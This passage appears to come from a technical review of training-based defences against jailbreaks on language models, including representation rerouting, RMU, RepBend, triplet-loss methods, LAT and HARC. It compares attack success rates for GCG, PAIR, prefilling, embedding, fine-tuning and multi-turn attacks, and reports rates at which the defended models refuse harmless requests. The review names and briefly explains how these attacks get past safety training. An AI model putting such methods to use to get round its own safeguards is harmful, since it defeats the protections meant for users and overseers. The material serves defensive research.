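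The paper doesn't fully explain how many requests the team removed. In the ablation, the team treats the text that bypasses refusals as an addition to the harmful set, and in an appendix they recommend applying the loss to the user's text as well as the assistant's, so some harmful requests probably stayed in the data.

The method also works on other kinds of models, given suitable training data. For a model that reads images, the team generated descriptions of photographs and had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers about them. For a model that calls software functions, the team had one language model write harmful requests and GPT-3.5-turbo carry them out, then used GPT-3.5-turbo's function calls as harmful examples.

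### The two losses

At each step, the algorithm draws a batch from each set and runs it through both the model in training and the frozen reference model. It collects the activations at a few chosen layers. Let $h$ be an activation in the model being trained and $h^*$ the activation for the same text in the reference model. The two losses are:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot h^*}{\|h\|_2\,\|h^*\|_2}\right) \ \text{on harmful text}, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h - h^*\|_2 \ \text{on harmless text}$$

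The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the rerouting loss is zero at angles of 90 degrees or more and no longer moves the vectors apart.

The retain loss measures Euclidean distance, which depends on length as well as direction. Suppose the original activation is $(3, 4)$ and training doubles it to $(6, 8)$. The direction is unchanged, so the cosine is still 1 and the rerouting loss has not improved. On harmless text, the same change would give a retain loss of 5.

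### The schedule and the published recipe

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the weights shift during training. With a coefficient $\alpha$ and $T$ steps in total, the loss at step $t$ is:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{RR}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained for 150 steps, which gives these weights:

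| Step | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 10 | 0 |
| 75 (halfway) | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 (end) | 5 | 5 |

The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so there is no damage to repair at first. The retain loss matters more as the activations change. The two losses have equal weights at the end, but the retain loss can have more influence because it has no upper limit, while the rerouting loss can never exceed 1. At step 150, a remaining cosine of 0.1 on harmful text adds 0.5 to the total loss, while activations on harmless text that have drifted by a distance of 1 add 5.

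The team applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put LoRA adapters on all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20. Adapters above layer 20 would be useless because later layers can't affect the activations of earlier ones. The settings for Mistral were the same, except that $\alpha$ was 5. With a batch size of 16, training uses at most 2,400 texts from each set. It took only 20 minutes on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, partly because RR has no counterpart to LAT's inner search.

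### How RMU differs

RMU, from which RR developed, has this loss:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \|h - c\,u\|_2^2 \ \text{(unwanted text)} \; + \; \alpha\,\|h - h^*\|_2^2 \ \text{(harmless text)}$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, chosen once before training, and $c$ sets the length of the target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses $c = 6.5$ and a retain weight $\alpha$ of 1,200.

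RMU's loss penalises any distance between a harmful activation and a fixed target vector. RR has no target, and its loss is zero for any activation at least 90° from the original, whatever its length. Suppose again that the original activation is $(3, 4)$, and that RMU's random direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The RMU target is then $6.5 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (5.2, 3.9)$.

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | RR loss | RMU loss on unwanted text |
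|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 | 4.85 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 85.45 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 129.65 |
| (5.2, 3.9), the RMU target | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

The vector $(-4, 3)$ satisfies RR perfectly but is much farther from the RMU target than the original activation is. The RMU target has a cosine of 0.96 with the original activation, so it would be almost no improvement under RR. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a random vector in such a space is usually nearly perpendicular to any given activation. RMU's target would therefore often satisfy RR too, but most solutions to RR would still be far from RMU's target.

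The fixed target helps explain why a model trained with RMU writes nonsense about the subjects it has unlearned. If training succeeds completely, every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same activation, $6.5u$ plus a small error. The layers above then receive almost no information about the text's content. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model's scores for possible next tokens more random. They checked this on 3,260 WMDP questions and found that the top score for each generated token was generally lower after RMU.

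Their analysis also explains why GCG works poorly against RMU. If the activations barely depend on the tokens, the gradients that guide GCG's search are close to zero, which makes the search harder. The model may still have the knowledge, though, so an attack that doesn't rely on those gradients could still succeed.

RMU also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Dang and colleagues found that, with $c$ fixed at 6.5, it worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 but had little effect at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training hardly changed them.

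Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length, which was 5 in the reported experiments. At layer 7, accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP fell from 63.7% in the original model to 28.8% with RMU and 23.7% with Adaptive RMU. On the cybersecurity questions, it fell from 43.5% to 28.8% and 26.5%, respectively. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 56.8% and 55.0%, so the extra forgetting included some general knowledge. Developers still have to find the multiple by trial and error, but they no longer need to search for a new length at every layer.

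Zou and colleagues compared RR's cosine loss with several alternatives. On Llama-3, the RMU loss failed to converge. A loss that drew a new random target with positive coordinates at every step did converge, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for RR. On Mistral, RMU converged, and attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.0% for RR, but its MT-Bench score was 7.1, compared with 7.5 for RR. The cosine loss was therefore more stable and preserved more ability, but it didn't always give the lowest attack success rate.

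### What successful training looks like

If RR has worked, activations on harmful text should differ sharply between the two models at the target layers. Zou and colleagues checked this by prefilling the opening words of instructions for making methamphetamine. In Llama-3, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations fell steeply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still processing those words. At layer 5, below the first target layer, it stayed about the same, as expected.

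The activations also became much longer, although the rerouting loss doesn't reward this. With a similar prompt about making a bomb, the increase was clear at layer 20 but small at layer 10. The team doesn't explain the growth. One possible reason is that a transformer's layers add to the residual stream, and adding a large perpendicular vector is one way to change a vector's direction. For example, adding $10 \times (-4, 3)$ to $(3, 4)$ gives $(-37, 34)$, which has a cosine of about 0.1 with the original and a length of about 50 instead of 5.

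When the team wrote the drug's name as "m-e-t-h", Mistral's activations changed only after it had started generating. The team says that under attack, the model commonly begins a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous. The published analysis covers only a handful of prompts, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how reliably it works.

The team estimated excessive refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A search for stock refusal phrases would have missed nonsense responses, so for the RR models they also measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. By this count, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

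If harmful text leaves a clear trace in the activations, a developer could monitor them instead of changing them. Zou and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on the same harmful and retain sets. The system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal as soon as a classifier flagged a token. They set the threshold so that false alarms on WildChat were about as frequent as with RR. Over five test conditions, the better classifier cut Llama-3's average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for RR. Mistral's fell from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for RR.

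The classifier can thus provide much of RR's benefit without changing the model's weights, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The team did not test attacks designed to fool the classifier. A developer could also use both, so that when RR makes the model produce nonsense, the classifier replaces it with a clear message that the request is harmful.

### Harm missing from the training data

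RR needs examples of the content it should prevent, so its main weakness is harm that the examples don't cover. To measure this, Zou and colleagues split their harmful data into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its protection in other categories depended on how similar they were to the training category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

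Mistral's protection carried over more evenly, which suggests that the problem depends partly on the model. Even so, training only on cybercrime may not block instructions for a chemical weapon. Measuring the attack success rate in each category can reveal this failure even when the overall average looks good.

The method doesn't apply to some attacks. The team gives the example of an attacker who alters an image so that a model mislabels it. No label is harmful in itself, so there are no harmful activations to reroute. The team also focused on single-turn conversations, in which an attacker can't build up to a harmful answer gradually.

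### Representation bending

RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaces RR's angle with a distance and adds two further terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h_s - h_s^*\|_2 \;-\; \alpha\,\|h_u - h_u^*\|_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

The first term keeps activations on safe text, $h_s$, close to those of the reference model. Safe text includes harmful requests followed by safe answers. The second term pushes activations on harmful answers, $h_u$, away from their original values. The third rewards a high average cosine similarity over all pairs of activations in $A_u$, a set collected on harmful requests. This is meant to draw them towards a single refusal-like direction so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The last term is the KL divergence on safe text,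 as in LAT's benign loss.

The team trained on samples from UltraChat and two collections of harmful and harmless prompts, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They found that layers 20 and above worked best. The table gives their results as percentages, with attack success averaged over eight benchmarks and general ability over eight tests. NPO (negative preference optimization) is an unlearning method that trains on outputs only.

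| Method | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: ability | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Llama-3-8B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.6 | 59.2 | 34.0 | 67.1 |
| RMU | 16.2 | 47.3 | 10.8 | 54.8 |
| NPO | 5.8 | 53.9 | 10.6 | 66.7 |
| RR, retrained by the RepBend team | 19.2 | 59.0 | 8.6 | 66.6 |
| RR, published model | 11.7 | 58.9 | 8.0 | 66.5 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 57.7 | 3.1 | 65.9 |

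RepBend has the lowest average attack success rate on both models. On Llama-3, its advantage over retrained RR comes entirely from attacks that use the model's internals, which succeeded 3.3% of the time against RepBend and 18.0% against RR. When the attacker could only send prompts, the rates were 3.0% against RepBend, 2.9% against RR and 1.1% against NPO. On these figures, a company that keeps its model's weights private has little reason to prefer RepBend to RR.

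The table also shows that Yousefpour and colleagues reduced successful attacks on Llama-3 with RMU, though the model's general ability fell by more than 12 points. RMU's failure to converge on Llama-3 in the earlier experiment therefore probably reflects its sensitivity to settings more than a basic incompatibility.

The results on excessive refusal depend on what data each model was trained on. On Llama-3, the published RR model answered 85.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest but only 52.4% of a harmless set from WildJailbreak. RepBend answered 84.1% and 89.2% of the same sets. The published RR model had XSTest in its retain set, while RepBend's training data came partly from WildJailbreak, so each did better on the dataset it had trained on. When the RepBend team retrained RR with their own setup, it also answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak questions. RepBend's higher WildJailbreak score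 therefore seems to come from its training data and settings, and there is no sign that its loss helps.

With little further tuning, the method also worked on a smaller and a larger model. The success rate of HarmBench's direct harmful requests fell from 11.6% to 6.6% on Gemma-2-2B and from 17.2% to 7.5% on Qwen-2.5-14B.

RepBend's main weakness is that the second term of its loss has no lower limit. Under RR, moving $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$ brings the loss to zero, its minimum. Under RepBend, that move gives a distance of about 7, while moving to $(-400, 300)$ gives a distance of about 500 and a much lower loss. Training can therefore keep stretching the activations until this damages the model. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to the weights on its loss terms and can produce gibberish. They also found that fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful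 content back.

### Contrastive representation learning

Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, address the missing limit with a triplet loss, a standard tool from face recognition. A triplet loss compares two distances and asks only that one exceed the other by a set margin. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average of the trained model's activations on the harmful texts in a batch, and let $b$ be an activation on harmless text. The two main terms are:

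$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(h, \bar{h}) - d(h, h^*) + m_h\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(b, b^*) - d(b, \bar{h}) + m_b\big)$$

The first term moves each harmful activation towards the harmful average and away from its original value. The second keeps each harmless activation close to its original value and far from the harmful average, a separation that neither RR nor RepBend explicitly trains for. The distance $d$ combines ordinary distance with the cosine, and a KL term again limits changes to the outputs on harmless text.

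Using only Euclidean distance, suppose the harmful average is $(-5, 1)$ and take the activation that moved from $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$. It is now 2.24 from the average and 7.07 from its original position. With a margin of 4, the harmful term is $\text{ReLU}(2.24 - 7.07 + 4) = 0$, so training doesn't move this activation any further. The actual margins were 1,500 for harmful text and 500 for harmless text. The team trained for 1,100 steps, using layers 20 to 31.

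A second version adds an adversary because a model with built-in refusals rarely enters a harmful state when it reads a plain request. The answers-only text in RR addresses the same problem. The adversary is a small trainable module that the team inserts into the residual stream at a random layer from 0 to 20 and trains to make harmful answers more likely. The resulting activations make up 30% of the harmful examples. The idea comes from latent adversarial training, but the loss here applies to activations instead of the refusal.

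Simko and colleagues compared both versions with the published RR and RepBend models on Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a newer variant of GCG that optimizes for a harmful answer as a whole instead of a fixed opening phrase. The embedding attack adds freely chosen vectors to the request instead of real tokens. The team tried six settings of this attack on each request and kept the most harmful result. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, graded by HarmBench's classifier except in the last column.

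| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG | GCG | Embedding | Embedding, graded by StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.5 | 31.3 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| RR | 13.8 | 2.9 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 2.9 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet loss with adversary | 3.8 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the grader matters for this family of methods. The team found that HarmBench's classifier tends to judge an answer by its first few tokens, so it can count a response as harmful even if the rest is incoherent. RR and its successors often produce such responses. StrongReject gives lower rates because it scores how harmful the whole answer is.

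These results don't show clearly whether the adversary helps. It reduced the embedding attack's success rate as scored by StrongReject but increased it as scored by HarmBench, and REINFORCE-GCG also did slightly better against the version with the adversary. The embedding test covered only 41 requests, so 12.2% is five successes and 4.9% is two. The adversary also lengthens training to as much as 12 hours on an H200, a larger GPU than the A100 that trained RR in 20 minutes.

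The margin may matter more than the extra separation between harmful and harmless text. When the team removed the separation and kept the margin, which leaves a loss much like RepBend's, the embedding attack succeeded on 7.3% of requests, as scored by StrongReject. It succeeded on 12.2% with the full triplet loss and 39.0% with RepBend. Different training settings could explain some of the gap between the full triplet loss and RepBend, since the RepBend model came from another team.

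The ranking of RR and RepBend is less certain than it appears in the table. Averaged over the six settings of the embedding attack, the success rates measured with StrongReject were 6.9% for RR and 8.5% for RepBend. In one setting, the rate was about 20% for RepBend and 2% for RR, but in another it was 2% for RepBend and 12% for RR. Testing only one setting could therefore have made either method look clearly better.

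All these methods assume that the same harmful content produces similar activations however it is written, and Simko and colleagues also tested this assumption. They rewrote 159 HarmBench requests and answers with random capitals and in five other languages. For each one, they divided how far training had moved the activations of each rewritten version by how far it had moved those of the original, and kept the lowest ratio. A ratio near 1 would mean that training affected every version about equally. The average ratio, using ordinary distance, was 0.63 for RR, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet versions. RR's effect therefore carries over to new forms of the same content but is weaker there, which gives an attacker who finds the right form a better chance.

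The same study reports worse general ability for RepBend than its inventors did. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the published RepBend model scored 49.1%, compared with 75.4% for the original Llama-3 and 74.3% for the triplet version. On TruthfulQA questions that require a written answer, RepBend's score fell from 46.4% to 2.1%. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported an average drop of only 1.2 points across eight tests, including GSM8K. A 26-point fall on one of the eight would by itself lower the average by 3.3 points, so either other scores rose or the two teams ran the tests differently.

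On Mistral, the triplet method beat RR only slightly on the embedding attack, and both defences failed far more often than on Llama-3. Like RR, the triplet method can make a model answer incoherently when it treats a harmless request as harmful.

### What a developer must know in advance

RR and targeted LAT both need harmless text to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but targeted LAT needs more for the harmful cases. For the anthrax question, RR needs only the instructions the model should not write. Targeted LAT also needs the request that leads to them, a refusal to pair with them, and a perturbation bound that suits the model and its layers.

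In practice, the difference is smaller for models that already refuse harmful requests. The RR recipe for Llama-3 adds refusals to the retain set, but they don't need to be paired with harmful answers. RepBend goes further by including harmful requests with safe answers in its safe text. RR also has settings to tune, including the layers and the coefficient $\alpha$.

RR suits a developer who can collect harmful text but hasn't settled on how the model should reply to it. Its results depend more on the choice of examples, because RR protects best against the kinds of content in its harmful set. LAT worked with less specific examples in the backdoor experiments, where general harmful text was enough.

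## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

In the 2024 papers that introduced them, LAT and RR both made Llama-3-8B-Instruct much harder to jailbreak. The papers used different attacks and different graders, so their numbers don't show which method protects better. Two later studies tested both methods against the same attacks, but neither settles the question. Another study tested only RR, which worked well on one model and poorly on another.

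### LAT's first results

Sheshadri and colleagues tested direct harmful requests and five attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeted LAT reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and of direct requests from 8.6% to zero. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 0.839 to 0.829.

The LAT model had also gone through refusal training and adversarial training on its embeddings. Refusal training alone explains much of the improvement, since it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks to 13.5% and of GCG to 3.9%. The adversarial training accounts for only 6.7 points of the 42-point fall in prefilling success, though this halved the rate that remained after refusal training. The 6.7-point difference is about two and a half standard errors across three training runs, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

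The PAIR results are better evidence that the adversarial part helps. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the full combination lowered it to 3.3%. A model that has only learned to refuse plainly worded requests may be easier to persuade with fluent prose, and training under perturbations seems to correct this.

The team compared LAT with R2D2 on Llama-2-7B-chat. R2D2 cut GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 0.7%, PAIR's from 17.7% to 6.5% and prefilling's from 27.7% to 7.3%. The team reports that LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 as many forward and backward passes. The LAT model also complied with slightly more harmless requests than the R2D2 model (96.2% vs. 93.8%) and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (0.586 vs. 0.569).

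Much of this advantage did not depend on perturbing the hidden layers. Adversarial training on the embeddings, without LAT, cut attack success to 3.0% for PAIR and 4.3% for prefilling with the same number of passes, and its MT-Bench score was higher, at 0.622. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it trains against, with a success rate of 0.7% compared with 1.9%. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that training by following gradients through continuous vectors takes less compute than training by searching for real tokens, but weaker evidence about which layer to perturb.

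The team also tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some of their prompts still worked.

### RR's first results

Zou and colleagues took their harmful requests from HarmBench and tested them under ten conditions. AutoDAN and TAP-T automatically write jailbreak prompts, and the translation attack translates the request into one of six other languages. The embedding and activation attacks change the model's internal vectors directly, so they require access to its weights. The table gives success rates as percentages.

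| Condition | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with R2D2 | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
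| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Activation attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

The average for Llama-3 fell by 90% from 38.1%. Prefilling, the embedding attack and the activation attack account for about two-thirds of that original figure, and someone typing into an ordinary chatbot can't use any of them. Over the other seven conditions, the average still fell from 17.8% to 2.4%.

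RR's weaknesses are clearer on Mistral, where PAIR still succeeded 23.3% of the time and TAP-T 17.5%. Both attacks produce fluent, readable prompts. R2D2 resisted GCG and translated requests better than RR did, although its average attack success rate was more than three times as high.

In later independent tests, Simko and colleagues found RR far less robust to embedding attacks than originally reported.

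RR reduced Llama-3's general ability only slightly in these tests. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8% to 68.3%.

The team also tested RR outside text chat. They used 133 harmful prompts about images, altered the images to make the model comply, and labelled the answers by hand. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that reads images, complied with 91.0% of these prompts before RR and 14.3% after it. An instruction to refuse unsafe questions gave no protection, as the model still complied with 96.2%. The team also gave Llama-3 100 requests to do harm by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. When the attacker forced the answer to begin with the name of a function, the model complied 82% of the time before RR and 14% after. Its score on a test of ordinary function calling rose from 74.8%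 to 76.0%. The LAT paper includes no comparable tests on images or function calls.

Another model, Cygnet, combines RR with other ways of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8% and its MT-Bench score was 8.21, both better than the original Llama-3's. But the paper doesn't separate the effects of Cygnet's components, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect of RR alone.

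### Different attacks and different graders

Both papers started from the same public model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so equivalent tests would have given about the same attack success rates before any defence. The next table compares those rates as percentages. It has two columns for Sheshadri and colleagues, who graded their attacks with StrongReject in their main results and with HarmBench's classifier in an appendix.

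| Attack | LAT tests, StrongReject | LAT tests, HarmBench | RR tests, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 54.0 | 18.7 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 72.9 | 84.9 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 59.6 | 44.5 |

The outer columns give each paper's main results, which differ by 36 points on prefilling. The middle column shows that the grader accounts for about two-thirds of this gap.

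StrongReject scores the whole answer to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. HarmBench's classifier relies on the first few tokens, so it is more likely to count as a success a response that opens with "Sure" and then becomes incoherent.

Neither grader is fully reliable. Sheshadri and colleagues read responses and estimated that in some cases most of the successes StrongReject had counted were false positives, so their published rates may be too high even with the stricter grader. Zou and colleagues checked the HarmBench classifier's labels by hand, which matters for RR because answers from RR models often turn to nonsense partway through.

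The choice of grader also changes which attack looks dangerous. Under StrongReject, PAIR was barely more successful than asking directly, but under HarmBench it succeeded more than half the time. The largest difference between graders was on Llama-2, where the many-shot attack's success rate was 20.8% under StrongReject and 94.9% under HarmBench.

Differences between defences can also disappear when the grader changes. With StrongReject, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time against Llama-2 trained on embedding attacks and 6.5% against the R2D2 version. With HarmBench, the rates were 17.7% and 18.0%. The team found that the broad comparisons between methods, including those with LAT, were similar under both graders, but small differences in their main results may still depend on the use of StrongReject.

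The two papers' results would not be comparable even if both used the same grader. In the two HarmBench columns, PAIR succeeded 54.0% of the time in one paper and 18.7% in the other. GCG was also stronger in the LAT tests, while prefilling was stronger in the RR tests. The attacks must therefore have differed in strength, and no single correction would make the columns comparable. Each attack's name covers many possible versions. PAIR's success depends on which model rewrites the request and how many attempts it gets, and Zou's group found that even the formatting of the prefilled opening affected how well prefilling worked.

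Percentage reductions in attack success are not a reliable way to compare the two methods. LAT cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 86% and RR by 96%, while both cut that of GCG by about 95%. However, a weak attack is easier to block than a strong one, and a grader's false alarms keep the measured success rate above zero even for a perfect defence. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of responses, a perfect defence would appear to cut a 20% success rate by 90% and an 80% rate by 97.5%.

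R2D2 doesn't provide a common point of comparison either, because the two papers report it on different models. PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2 on Mistral and 18.0% on Llama-2, both graded by HarmBench. The undefended Mistral was already much easier to jailbreak, so neither figure shows how R2D2 would have done on Llama-3.

### Both methods under the same attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked nine public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included the models released by the inventors of RR and LAT, the LAT team's refusal-trained control, the original model and an "uncensored" version trained to comply with every request. They graded all the responses with StrongReject.

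Five of the attacks used only text, including GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR. Six tampered with the model itself by perturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The team required each attack to work on any request, whereas attackers usually tailor a prompt to a single request. They also tried Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack.

Some of these attacks succeeded against every safety-trained model, including those trained with RR and LAT. Fine-tuning and Cascade were the most effective. The fine-tuning attacks needed at most 64 examples and 16 training steps, and they did better than the best of the five text attacks on eight of the nine models, all but the uncensored one. Cascade's success matters more for a company that keeps its weights private, because the attack needs only a conversation with the model. The original tests of RR and LAT did not include an attack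 that builds up over a conversation.

The study mainly examined what attacks reveal, and its larger experiment concerned unlearning. Its discussion of the jailbreak results doesn't rank RR against LAT. The study reports that three underlying patterns explain 96% of the variation in attack success, and that in the largest pattern the success rates of all the attacks rise and fall together. This might mean that robustness is largely one general property, so a model that resists one attack tends to resist the rest.

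That conclusion is shaky because nine models can produce at most eight independent patterns in the data, so three will explain a lot regardless. The team also measured how much each attack increased harmful responses. The uncensored model complied before any attack, so no attack could raise its score by much, and this alone would make the attacks' results look correlated. Three members of the team had also worked on LAT, one of the methods compared.

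In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with both methods themselves, as baselines for their own defence, CC-Delta. This defence adjusts a model's activations while it runs. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifts them back.

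The team used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They applied twelve jailbreaks to 404 test requests, which gave 4,848 attack prompts per model. They trained the RR and LAT models with the procedures and data from the original papers. The safety score is 1 minus the average StrongReject score. The utility score averages MMLU, IFEval (a test of instruction-following), and the fluency of the model's responses as judged by another language model.

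LAT was safer than CC-Delta's strongest setting on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1 the two were about equally safe, but CC-Delta kept much more of the model's utility. A developer can also adjust CC-Delta's strength at any time, but has to retrain the model to change LAT's.

RR generally did worse than every other method in the study because its fluency fell close to zero on every model except Llama-3.1. However, the team measured fluency on responses to harmful requests, and RR is meant to disrupt those responses. A polite refusal gets the maximum fluency score, while the nonsense that RR often produces gets almost zero, even though both keep the harmful information from the user.

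Suppose a model scores 0.7 on MMLU, 0.7 on IFEval and 1.0 on fluency, for an average of 0.8. If its responses to harmful requests become gibberish and only its fluency score changes, falling to 0, the average drops to 0.47. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse clearly may agree with this way of scoring. But the lower average doesn't show that RR damaged the models' answers to ordinary questions, and it isn't evidence that LAT is the better defence against jailbreaks.

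RR's retain set for Llama-3 includes refusals, which may explain Llama-3.1's better fluency, since a model that keeps its refusals will turn down a plain harmful request in good English. If the team used that recipe unchanged on Gemma and Qwen, its choice of layers and loss weights may not have suited those models.

### RR on Llama and Qwen

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained RR, but not LAT, as a baseline in *HARC*. Their own method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC), uses two directions in the residual stream. One is active when a request is harmful, and the other when the model is about to refuse. HARC trains the model so that the two become active together, while it reads the request and while it writes the answer.

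The team tested four attacks on requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection, and used GPT-4o to grade the responses. The attacks were PAIR; PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively; DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction; and CodeAttack, which disguises it as a programming task. The table shows the average attack success rate, the rate of refusing harmless requests from a test called CoCoNot, and the average score on five ability tests, all as percentages. Each row comes from a single training run.

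| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B: ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Qwen-2.5-7B: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 | 7.4 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 9.4 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7 | 27.5 | 64.7 | 25.7 | 40.9 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 22.1 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 15.4 | 70.3 |
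| RR | 12.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 | 50.9 | 8.1 | 70.1 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 8.1 | 67.0 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 71.7 |

On Llama-3.1, RR worked as claimed, cutting attack success by almost three-quarters with no increase in refusals on CoCoNot and almost no loss of ability. On Qwen, half the attacks still worked, and DeepInception succeeded slightly more often with RR than without it (64.7% vs. 63.7%).

The row for fine-tuning on refusals is a useful control that the original RR paper lacked. Chua's group took harmful prompts from RR's published training set and paired them with refusals. Training on these pairs protected Llama-3.1 nearly as well as RR did, and protected Qwen much better. It also made the models refuse about five times as many harmless requests as RR did. In this study, RR's main advantage over ordinary training is therefore that, when it works, it doesn't make the model overcautious. DPO protected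 Llama-3.1 better than RR and was similarly overcautious, but it used different data, so that comparison is less direct.

RR's weakness on Qwen is harder to interpret. The people who ran this test were promoting a competing method, HARC, and had more reason to tune it than RR. Zou's group developed RR on Llama-3 and Mistral, and in both 2026 studies RR did best on the Llama model. Anyone applying RR to another model family should expect to search for new settings, and should test the result before relying on it.

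The study also bears on RR's central assumption, that harmful answers produce similar activations however the user phrased the request. Before designing HARC, the team examined successful jailbreaks using CodeAttack, PAIR and DAN, which asks the model to play a character without rules. For each kind, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along the harmfulness and refusal directions at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

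At the end of the prompt, DAN left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR did the opposite, and CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. During the answer, the DAN and PAIR activations returned to the region where ordinary harmful text lies, while CodeAttack's signals stayed weak.

This is good evidence for the assumption when the attack ends in ordinary harmful prose, and against it when the answer is code. RR's results on Llama-3.1 follow the same pattern. PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 11.7% and PAP's from 65.5% to 3.5%, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 27.7%. The explanation doesn't extend to Qwen, where the team found similar activations but PAIR still succeeded 51.5% of the time against RR. The cause is probably how RR was tuned for that model.

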